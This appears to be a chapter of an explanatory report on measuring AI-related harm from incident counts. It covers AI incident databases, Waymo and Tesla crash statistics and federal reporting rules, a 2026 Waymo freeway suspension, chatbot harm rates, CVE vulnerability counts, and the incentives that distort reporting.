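Public health agencies have long worked with incomplete counts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments couldn't measure infections precisely, but they could often judge whether an outbreak was growing, at its peak or in decline. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* applies this approach to AI. Santoro has advised the project on classifying incidents that this paper belongs to. It proposes six phases for each type of incident:

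1. No evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody has found one.
2. Rare occurrence: incidents appear now and then, at a very low rate for the amount of use.
3. Rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use, and nobody has effective controls in place.
4. Endemic and unmitigated: the rate has stopped growing but stays high.
5. Endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
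6. Rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild because the controls are working.

The phases are meant to help governments choose a response. A rare type of incident might need only monitoring, while one in rapid expansion might justify an urgent investigation. To assign a phase, the researchers correct the counts for late reports, divide by an estimate of exposure where they have one, and try to remove the effect of media attention. They then look at how high the adjusted figure is and whether it is rising or falling.

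They tested the method on self-driving cars because California provides unusually good data. The state requires companies that test these cars on its public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. The researchers had 793 of these collision reports. The AI Incident Database had only 75 incidents involving self-driving cars, even though it covered a longer period and more places. The probability that the database recorded a California collision must therefore have been below 10%.

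The low recording probability matters mostly because the database's count did not rise and fall with the state's. The researchers used each source separately to assign a phase to every month from January 2019 to February 2025. The two phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures the share of the possible improvement over chance that two sources achieve, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062. Delays in news coverage did not explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction still produced no significant correlation.

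The two sources can diverge. In October 2023, the company Cruise suspended its self-driving cars after one of them dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the state's data fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, however, the level of incidents involving self-driving cars was slightly higher in the following six months than in the previous six. The researchers attribute this to heavy press coverage.

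This comparison is somewhat unfair to the database. It includes incidents from other states and incidents involving Teslas, which a human driver supervises, while California's reports cover only tests in that state. The database also had no incidents in 46 of the months, and California had at least one collision every month, so those 46 could never have matched. The paper bases its percentages on 85 months, but its dates cover only 74. The exact kappa therefore deserves little weight, but the weak correlation is still good evidence that news-based counts are a poor guide to when collisions increase.

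The researchers then read the database's reports to see whether human judgement could do better. They excluded Teslas and incidents outside California, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in risk would come mainly from changes in miles driven. They identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, an injury crash involving a Cruise car in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal in October 2023. In their view, this reading recovered two of the most important shifts in California's data.

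This is a weak test of expert judgement. The nearest shifts the researchers' software found in the state's data were in December 2021 and August 2023, so one of the two matches is six months off. They had also analysed that data for the same paper, and no outside panel took part. A fairer test would give the database's reports to several experts who had never seen the state's figures. The researchers acknowledge that their reading identifies changes in how widely companies deployed the cars, not in how dangerous each car was.

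Their second test covered 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, for which no mandatory reports exist. They estimated exposure from the number of stars, or public bookmarks, that eight deepfake tools had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They also adjusted for how often people searched Google for "deepfake". A statistical method for detecting sudden shifts found one in the adjusted risk in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. The adjusted risk then averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean for the remaining 43 months.

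The paper links this shift to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. Roop's GitHub page dates from May 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, so the link can't be right for Roop. The date of the shift is also uncertain. In a separate check, the researchers reran the analysis with three assumptions about how quickly old stars lose their value. Two gave February 2022 as the date of the main shift, and the third, which had been used for the March 2022 result, gave September 2021. The general finding that deepfake risk rose and stayed high is more reliable than the exact month.

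GitHub stars are also a doubtful measure of exposure. The students in Almendralejo used a commercial app, so their use would not have added any stars. From February to September 2025, the database gained about 13 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. Yet a more detailed version of the analysis put the adjusted risk close to its long-run average, because the tools had gained so many stars. The researchers leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or only appeared to because stars had grown faster than incidents.

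*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* concludes that statistics from incident databases are not enough to assign a phase and that experts have to interpret them. Its conference abstract describes the framework's contribution as "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". This conclusion is sensible, though the evidence that the statistics are inadequate is stronger than the evidence that experts can assign phases correctly. Expert statements can also gain authority as they spread. The researchers mention a blog post from the AI Incident Database that called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline attributed a similar claim to a "study".

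### When the total matters more

The total number of harms can grow while the rate falls. In the chatbot example at the start of this section, harm per conversation fell by a fifth while the number of harms rose from 1,000 to 1,600. Mengesha and colleagues classify a harm as "mitigating" if exposure is growing and harm per use is falling. They apply this label to their own estimates for suicidal users, even though the number of harmful conversations rose by about 1.6 million. They therefore advise reading the label alongside the totals.

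An average rate can also fall while the people most at risk become less safe. Suppose a chatbot has 90 million adult users and 10 million teenage users, and that one in a million adults and ten in a million teenagers suffer serious harm each year. That makes 190 harms, or 1.9 per million users. The next year, another 100 million adults join, and the rate among teenagers rises to twelve in a million. There are now 310 harms among 200 million users, or 1.55 per million. The company could truthfully announce an 18% fall in its rate of serious harm, although adults are no safer and teenagers are in more danger.

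Rates differ at least this much in real usage data. Anthropic found almost no risk of disempowerment in conversations about software but some risk in about 9.5% of those about relationships and lifestyle. If relationship conversations grew from 5% to 8% of the total by replacing software conversations, the overall rate would rise by about 0.3 percentage points even if Claude replied as before. Publishing separate rates for each topic and age group would prevent both kinds of confusion. Santoro wants medical rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care for a similar reason. But the smaller groups would have fewer incidents, so their rates would vary more by chance.

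Rates are better for choosing between two products or checking whether a redesign worked. The total is the right figure for deciding how many counsellors a crisis line needs or how much money a compensation fund should hold, because those needs depend on how many people are harmed. The total also matters more when a single event could be catastrophic, since even a very low rate per conversation can still produce one over billions of conversations.

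The total also matters when the people harmed never used the system. If a company's image generator produces twice as many pictures and the number of fake nudes stays the same, the rate of abuse per picture falls by half, but the people shown in the fake nudes are harmed just as much.

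## Crash rates of self-driving cars

Driving is the field where people can best measure how often AI causes harm. A collision leaves dents, injuries and sensor recordings, and a robotaxi company knows how far its cars have travelled. Police have also recorded human drivers' crashes for decades, so researchers can compare robotaxis with human drivers. The comparison still depends on which crashes companies have to report and how researchers calculate the human crash rate.

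### Which crashes companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required crash reports since 2021 under its Standing General Order. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies to more than eighty named companies that make or operate vehicles with either of two kinds of software. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, can do all the driving under at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must watch the road throughout. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, despite its name.

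Companies have five days to report a crash involving either an automated driving system or driver assistance if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag, or involves a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if any vehicle has to be towed. Companies must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems, but not those involving driver assistance.

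The 2025 amendment raised the threshold for these monthly reports. Companies previously had to report crashes with any injury or property damage, according to the law firm Buchalter (2023). Now the damage must be likely to exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle in the crash or struck another vehicle or object. If a driver hits a waiting robotaxi and does $400 of damage, the company no longer has to report it, but it must still report the same damage if the robotaxi hits another car. The number of reports could therefore have fallen in mid-2025 without any change in safety.

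The new wording also seems to leave out some crashes that cause minor injuries. Suppose a car bumps a stationary robotaxi, causing $600 of damage and giving the passenger a sore neck. If nobody goes to hospital, the crash meets neither the five-day criteria nor the monthly ones.

A company must report a crash once it hears about it from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not verified the facts. But companies do not hear about every crash. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets constantly, while someone who crashes their own car with driver assistance on may never tell the manufacturer. A carmaker whose vehicles transmit crash data automatically will learn of more crashes and have to report more, so ranking carmakers by number of reports would penalise those with the best data.

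NHTSA publishes most of what companies submit, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation software, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders can't tell whether an update made the cars safer if they don't know the version, and they may be unable to tell who hit whom without the written account.

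Researchers also have to clean the data before they can count crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that 1,692 records of crashes involving highly automated vehicles between July 2021 and December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents. General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise, for example, had both reported every Cruise crash. According to NHTSA, some companies also misclassified driver assistance as automated driving, or the reverse.

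### Thirty seconds or five

Drivers often switch off assistance software, or the software hands back control, just before a crash. Under the federal order, a crash counts if the software was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash ended. A failed attempt to turn it on during that period also counts.

Tesla uses a shorter window in its own safety figures. In its 2020 Impact Report, Tesla said it counted crashes in which Autopilot, its older driver-assistance system, had switched off within the previous five seconds. It counted only crashes that set off an airbag or another active restraint, which in practice meant most crashes at about 12 mph or more. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* describes similar rules for Full Self-Driving, under which a "major collision" is one that sets off an airbag or another restraint fired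 by a small explosive charge, such as some seat-belt tensioners.

Suppose a Tesla with Full Self-Driving on drifts towards the shoulder. The driver takes over and turns the software off, but she overcorrects and hits a barrier twelve seconds after taking over. The airbags inflate. Tesla has to report this crash to NHTSA because the software was on within the previous 30 seconds. But Tesla would not count it in its own figures for Full Self-Driving, because the software had been off for more than five seconds.

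Conversely, some crashes that Tesla would count as major collisions do not have to be reported under the federal order. One example is a slower crash with the software on, in which the seat-belt tensioners fire but the airbags do not, and a truck tows the car away but nobody goes to hospital. The order would not require a report because towing now triggers one only for automated driving systems.

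Counting crashes in which the software was on within 30 seconds of impact, or within five, does not show whether the software caused them. At 70 mph a car covers about 940 metres in 30 seconds, enough time for a driver to make a new mistake unrelated to the software. In five seconds it covers about 160 metres, and a driver who takes over in a bad situation may not lose control until later. Publishing how many seconds before impact the software was last on would be more useful, because readers could then apply either limit.

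### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes the most detailed crash figures of any robotaxi company. Its latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
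|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag inflated in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The estimated totals, based on the crash rates, are about 182 for Waymo and about 1,023 for human drivers. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the estimates are three for Waymo and about 58 for human drivers.

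The estimate for serious crashes is much less certain because it depends on only three crashes. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%, compared with about 79% to 85% for injury crashes. Both intervals are far from zero, so chance is a very poor explanation for Waymo's results. But the intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark, which could shift both estimates by more than chance could.

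### How to build a human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They count only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so the researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

The researchers also correct the human benchmark for injury crashes that drivers never report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the researchers count every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the human rate by almost half. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower. The correction is a national estimate and could be wrong for particular cities, but most of Waymo's advantage does not depend on it. Waymo's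 rate of crashes in which an airbag deploys is also 82% lower than the human rate, and that comparison uses no such correction.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. When two human drivers collide, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's count, so Waymo uses crashed vehicles per mile for both itself and human drivers. In 2022 American police reported about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the human crash figure would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

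Most of Waymo's choices are reasonable, but its percentages for individual cities depend as much on how often human drivers crash as on how often Waymo's cars do. Waymo's injury crash rate is 90% below the human benchmark in San Francisco and 71% below it in Phoenix, although its cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco. The human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, more than three times Phoenix's 1.95. Waymo's San Francisco rate is only about 66% below the Phoenix benchmark.

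The official mileage data also do not show when people drove. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if Waymo does a larger share of its driving at night than other motorists do, and too high if it does a smaller share. A benchmark that is too low understates Waymo's advantage.

Tesla's comparison with the average American driver is much weaker. Tesla estimates the national rate from a federal sample of crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle was towed, and it counts every vehicle involved. But it counts its own crashes only when an airbag or similar restraint went off. A crash that breaks a car's wheel without setting off its airbags can therefore add to the national rate but not to Tesla's. The federal sample also doesn't suitably separate highway crashes from those on other roads, so Tesla estimates the split from crashes of its own manually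 driven cars.

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman rejects Tesla's claim of seven times fewer major collisions and calls Tesla's document "marketing puffery". Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may skew the national average in either direction. It considers a comparison with manually driven Teslas more direct, because the same equipment records both groups. However, drivers choose when to use the software and may turn it off in heavy rain or confusing traffic. The result also reflects both the software and the person watching it, since an alert driver can correct a mistake in time to prevent a crash.

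Some of Tesla's figures also rest on very few crashes. According to EVwire, cars using Full Self-Driving had three collisions in 65.5 million kilometres on European highways, while manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 137 in 578.1 million. The manual rate is about five times the Full Self-Driving rate, but with only three collisions in the Full Self-Driving group, the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.8 to 25, even if both groups drove in identical conditions.

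### Outside checks and criticisms

The best outside check on Waymo comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. In its study, Teoh and colleagues read the accounts of the robotaxi crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, rather than estimating how many crashes human drivers fail to report. After excluding crashes off public roads and those in which a human was driving, they judged that only 22% of the remaining 736 were, or might have been, serious enough to report.

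Waymo's cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). That rate was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas and years, and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 200 crashes, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly dismissed more than 130 of Waymo's crashes as too minor. That is unlikely because two of the three researchers had to agree on each case or settle it by discussion.

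The study relies on Waymo's own mileage figures and crash descriptions, so it is not fully independent of the company. No federal rule requires companies to report their mileage, and Waymo's competitors publish little or none. IIHS therefore couldn't calculate a rate for any other robotaxi company. Teoh and colleagues also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow.

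The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though Waymo had driven little there. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes get reported to police. If the city's police record fewer minor crashes than police elsewhere, human drivers there will look safer than they are. This could also help explain why Waymo's own analysis, which focuses on injuries and airbags, finds a much larger reduction in San Francisco. Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier research.

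Another criticism is that Waymo's cars keep changing. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven with older software (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that its mileage has grown so quickly that most of the total is recent, and that splitting the data into shorter periods would make the results less certain.

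Waymo's reply is convincing for serious injuries but not for injuries in general. Its cars had driven just over 220 million miles in total by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026), so they drove about 50 million more in the following three months. Over that distance, human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes, and Waymo's cars would have had about 34 at their average rate. That is enough to show whether the latest software is much better or worse than that average. Human drivers would have had only about eleven serious crashes over the same distance, and Waymo's cars would probably have had one or none, which is too few for the same comparison.

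Critics also point out that a robotaxi driving between rides has nobody inside to injure. This must lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat. Waymo answers that its injury figures include pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Since the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, empty cars probably explain only a small part of the difference.

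Reimer also objects to calling the cars autonomous, because remote staff can help when a car encounters a situation it can't handle. Waymo says an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry best practice. The crash rate reflects the whole service, including those staff. A company that used the same software with fewer or less experienced remote staff might have a different crash rate.

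### Being in a crash and being at fault

Waymo's figures include every crash in which another road user or object touched one of its moving or stopped cars, regardless of who was to blame. They leave out properly parked cars, because police records do not treat them as vehicles in the crash. Many of the crashes seem to be other drivers' mistakes. In Waymo's data, 88 of the roughly 182 injury crashes were rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

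Comparing only Waymo's at-fault crashes with all human crashes would be unfair, because the human total includes many drivers who were not at fault. Crashes recorded by American police involve an average of 1.8 vehicles. If exactly one vehicle is at fault in each crash, human-driven vehicles are at fault in about 56% of their crashes. Tesla has pointed out that another vehicle hit the Tesla from behind in more than 35% of Autopilot crashes, but manually driven cars are also hit from behind.

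A count of all crashes also includes those that a self-driving car helped cause without being legally at fault. For example, a robotaxi that brakes sharply for a plastic bag may not be at fault when the car behind hits it, but a human driver might have avoided the collision by driving on. If such braking were common, other vehicles should hit Waymo's cars at a higher rate than they hit human-driven cars. The rate is lower, which suggests that sudden stops are not causing many extra crashes.

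Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because people usually claim against the driver they consider responsible. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers over about 25 million miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with human drivers in recent car models, which have better safety features, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

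### Why deaths are harder to compare

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company can drive for years without learning much about its death rate. Suppose a fleet has driven n miles with no deaths. If the true rate is r deaths per mile and deaths occur independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the value of r that would make this chance 5%. Solving e^(−rn) = 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is

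r = 3/n

A fleet with a death rate above 3/n per mile would have less than a 5% chance of driving n miles without a death.

Teoh and colleagues found no reports of fatal crashes involving highly automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Waymo drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in that period, so the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3 per 50 million miles, or 6 per 100 million. The US rate has recently been about 1.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo's record was therefore compatible with a death rate five times the national average. If its rate had equaled the national average, it would have had a 55% chance of no deaths over that distance.

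To show a death rate below 1.2 per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive 250 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.2 per 100 million). Waymo's cars have now driven further than that, but they have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car hit vehicles waiting at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and someone in another car died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Nothing suggests that the Waymo was to blame in either case, but a count that ignores fault includes both deaths.

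The 3/n upper bound applies only when a fleet has had no deaths. For two deaths, the same kind of calculation gives an upper bound of about 6.3/n. If those were the only two deaths in Waymo's 271 million miles, its rate would be about 0.7 per 100 million miles, with an upper bound of about 2.3. The estimate is below the national average, but the upper bound is nearly twice that average, so the data do not yet show whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths per mile.

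The national average is also a poor benchmark for Waymo. It includes rural highways and freeways, where crashes happen at high speed, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets. It also counts people killed per mile, while Waymo's method would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes, and a single death may involve more than one vehicle. Waymo has published a separate human benchmark for fatal crashes but says it hasn't driven enough miles to use it. For now, the company includes deaths in the category of serious injury or worse.

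Waymo has also used simulation to estimate its effect on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids some common causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding and drunk driving. But a simulation based on human crashes can't include crashes that only a robotaxi would get into.

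### The freeway suspension of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In San Francisco the next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other cities too. This was the second halt of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

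Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had already passed ramp closure signs and entered closed lanes several times in April and May, again without a collision. Waymo paused its freeway service in May, recalled the software in June and resumed rides in July after an update. The DMV said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite these corrections.

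Waymo's 82% figure compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, so it doesn't contradict the DMV's decision. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Even a freeway crash rate would not have included these incidents, because nothing was hit. The federal order doesn't require companies to report them either, although NHTSA can investigate them. Crash rates also exclude cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without a collision.

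The absence of collisions in the closures is weak evidence that the cars were safe there. If Waymo's cars had entered closed lanes 20 times without hitting anyone, the chance of a collision on each entry could still be as high as one in seven under the 3/n bound. A collision there could also cause severe harm, because people work on foot in these areas and do not expect traffic. Since the whole fleet runs similar software, a fault that sends one car into a closure can send others in after it, as apparently happened near Burlingame.

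Publishing near misses as a separate figure beside the crash rate would therefore make sense. The most useful rate here would be the number of closed-lane entries per thousand construction zones encountered. Waymo's own logs may be a poor source for the number of zones, because federal regulators found that its software had failed to recognise freeway construction zones. An outside analyst could count the zones by matching the cars' locations with the state's records of lane closures.

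A near-miss rate would be useful for checking whether a software update worked. It would be poor for comparing Waymo with human drivers, because police rarely learn about a driver who strays into a closed lane and leaves without hitting anything. Companies would also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, since a firm with sensitive sensors could record far more of them than one that logs only emergency braking.

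The number of recalls is a worse measure of safety. A recall may fix anything from a trivial fault to a deadly one, and a company that recalls its software promptly will have more recalls than one that denies the problem. Individual recalls are still worth listing, with the fault, the date of the repair and any later recurrence. For Waymo, the list would show that its cars were entering closures again within about four months of returning to the freeways. It would not show whether the update had made this less frequent, because Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by then.

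The suspension may also have affected safety. Waymo's cars now take longer routes on surface streets, and some passengers may have switched to human drivers, who have more injury crashes than Waymo on those streets. To work out whether the suspension prevented more harm than it caused, the DMV would need to know how often Waymo's cars injure people on freeways and how likely the cars are to hit a worker when they enter a closure.

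## Drawing safety conclusions from incident counts

A chatbot company has no human benchmark like the one for Waymo's cars, so it usually has to compare versions of its own product. Which version looks safer can depend on which figure the company uses. Suppose it runs two versions for a year and records the following.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200 million | 800 million |
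| Complaints | 100 | 240 |
| Confirmed harms | 20 | 64 |
| Serious confirmed harms | 4 | 24 |
| Complaints per 100 million conversations | 50 | 30 |
| Confirmed harms per 100 million | 10 | 8 |
| Serious harms per 100 million | 2 | 3 |

B handled four times as many conversations as A. Per conversation, it had 40% fewer complaints and 20% fewer confirmed harms, but 50% more serious harms. A newspaper that printed only the totals would call B more dangerous, because B had more of all three.

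The difference in serious harms could easily be chance. A handled a fifth of all conversations, so if the versions were equally safe, each of the 28 serious harms would have had a one-in-five chance of happening with A. The expected number for A would be 5.6, and it had four. The chance of four or fewer is

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(28, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(28−k), summed from k = 0 to 4, ≈ 0.31

If the two versions were equally safe, A would therefore look at least this good about 31% of the time. The 95% interval for B's rate of serious harm runs from about half to nearly six times A's rate.

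The difference in confirmed harms could also be chance. By the same method, if the versions were equally safe, A would have 20 or more of the 84 confirmed harms about 23% of the time. Only the gap in complaints is too large to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. But the number of complaints is also the easiest of the three counts to change without making anyone safer. If the company moved the complaint button to a less obvious menu when it launched B, people with minor problems may have given up on complaining.

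Each figure is still useful for some decision. The company can use the totals to work out how many investigators it needs, and the complaint rate to plan its support desk. If B grows to 1.2 billion conversations a year, the desk should expect about 360 complaints. The rate of confirmed harms is the natural figure for choosing between versions, though here it favours B only weakly.

The serious harms are a reason to read all 28 case files. If 15 of B's 24 cases involved wrong advice about drug doses, the company would have a fault to fix, whichever version was safer on average.

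The company might also reasonably go back to A without waiting for a statistically significant result. If the measured rates are right, A would have caused 16 serious harms and 64 less serious ones over B's 800 million conversations, compared with B's 24 and 40. Eight fewer serious harms may be worth 24 more of the less serious ones, especially if the serious ones include deaths. At the current level of use, it would take about seven years of data to confirm a gap of this size, and B would have caused 168 serious harms by then.

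### Software flaws and the effect of looking harder

Most publicly known software flaws have an identifier in the catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of CVE identifiers published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. The count varies by source. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives 100,222 from the security firm VulnCheck and 97,664 from the website CVE.ICU the next morning.

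The number of recorded flaws can double without software becoming twice as bad, because a bug found in October may have been in the program for ten years. VulnCheck believes that researchers found most of the year's flaws with the help of AI, according to *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026). This is an estimate, because most records do not include the discovery method. In its mid-year report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), the company could identify only 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery.

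The total also depends on who issues the identifiers. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?*, links the rise from 26,235 identifiers in 2020 to 32,365 in 2021 largely to a security firm that had just gained the right to issue them. He calculates that at least 4,000 of the roughly 48,000 identifiers published in 2025 did not represent distinct flaws. Falls can be just as misleading, and Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that a dip often means staff were ill or on holiday.

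Tracking serious cases separately helped the Bureau of Justice Statistics distinguish real changes from the effects of better record-keeping, but it does not work here. According to monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), the number of flaws rated high or critical rose faster than the total, from about 19,500 in 2025 to about 53,500 in the first eleven months of 2026. The new methods evidently find serious flaws as well as trivial ones. The ratings also measure how much damage an attacker could do, and most of the flaws have never been used in a known attack.

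VulnCheck puts the share of flaws that attackers exploit at about 1.4%, both for the first half of 2026 and for the year to mid-November. When the total number of flaws doubles, a steady share means that attackers are exploiting twice as many, since 1.4% of 50,000 is 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. The number of attacks may not have doubled, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

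The share in fact fell between 2025 and 2026. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2025, or 1.8% of all flaws recorded that year. By mid-November 2026 it had added 1,363 for the year, according to Cornelißen. That was 54% more than in all of 2025, with seven weeks still to go, while the number of recorded flaws had risen by 108%. Defenders had more urgent repairs to make, but the increase was much smaller than the growth in recorded flaws suggests.

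Garrity's 1.4% is the number of flaws newly listed as exploited divided by the number newly published in the same period. Because many of the listed flaws were published earlier, the figure is not the chance that attackers will exploit a newly published flaw. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, so it is too early to tell how dangerous the flaws found in 2026 are.

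The comparison is fairer when each group has the same follow-up period. Garrity found that attackers had exploited about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, close to his figures of 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. At least until June, attackers were not exploiting more flaws this quickly, despite the surge in new ones.

The website Zero Day Clock deliberately does not divide the number of exploited flaws by the number published. More organisations can now issue identifiers, which increases the number of published flaws but not the number that attackers exploit. This is a good reason not to compare 1.4% with the 2.7% that Garrity gives for late 2023. The problem matters less over a few months, because the set of issuers has less time to change.

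Even the number of exploited flaws depends on who is watching. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 from January to August 2026. Zero Day Clock, which combines several catalogues, counted 674 over the same period. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how VulnCheck set up decoy computers and saw attackers use eight flaws in a medical records program, none of which was on the US government's list. More decoys would raise the count even if attackers did nothing new. But Google's much narrower count also rose, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so some of the increase is probably real.

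### Who gains from a high or low count

A company that looks hard for harms will find more of them. Suppose two companies' chatbots each contribute to 100 serious injuries a year. The first company follows up every complaint and finds 60 of its injuries, while the second waits to hear from lawyers and finds 15. If both publish their totals, the first company looks four times as dangerous, and a regulator that fined companies for each reported injury would fine it four times as much.

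The law can make this worse. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that a plaintiff's lawyer would want to obtain, through the courts, any honest, detailed account of what went wrong. The companies that understand their failures best therefore have the strongest reason not to write them down. Wei and Heim cite evidence from other fields that firms expecting a lawsuit may deliberately keep fewer records, and a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

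Companies also gain from narrow or vague definitions. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers withheld documents about safety defects from NHTSA when its rules were unclear. One maker denied that a problem concerned safety and later recalled its cars for it. Some US states did not require companies to report a data breach if the stolen data was encrypted, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed the loophole, consumers' complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, which suggests that the wording had affected how well companies protected data.

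Campaigners for stricter rules gain from broad definitions and raw totals, much as both sides in the Guantánamo dispute chose the figures that suited them. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* described a call for mandatory reporting and noted that incidents "appear to be surging", with a rise of almost 50% in the OECD's monitor between April and October. That figure isn't adjusted for changes in the amount of AI news. The case for mandatory reporting doesn't depend on a surge, and poor data is arguably a better reason for it.

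People also start to manipulate a count once it brings rewards or penalties. Jericho describes researchers who "farm" CVE identifiers by requesting a new one for each lightly altered copy of the same hobby program, presumably because a long list of discoveries looks impressive. A chatbot company that promised to halve complaints could lower its count by hiding the complaint button, which would be easier than improving the chatbot.

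An outside reviewer could catch this by grading a random sample of conversations each month. If complaints fell by half but the share of harmful replies stayed the same, the company had probably made complaining harder.

### Getting people to report

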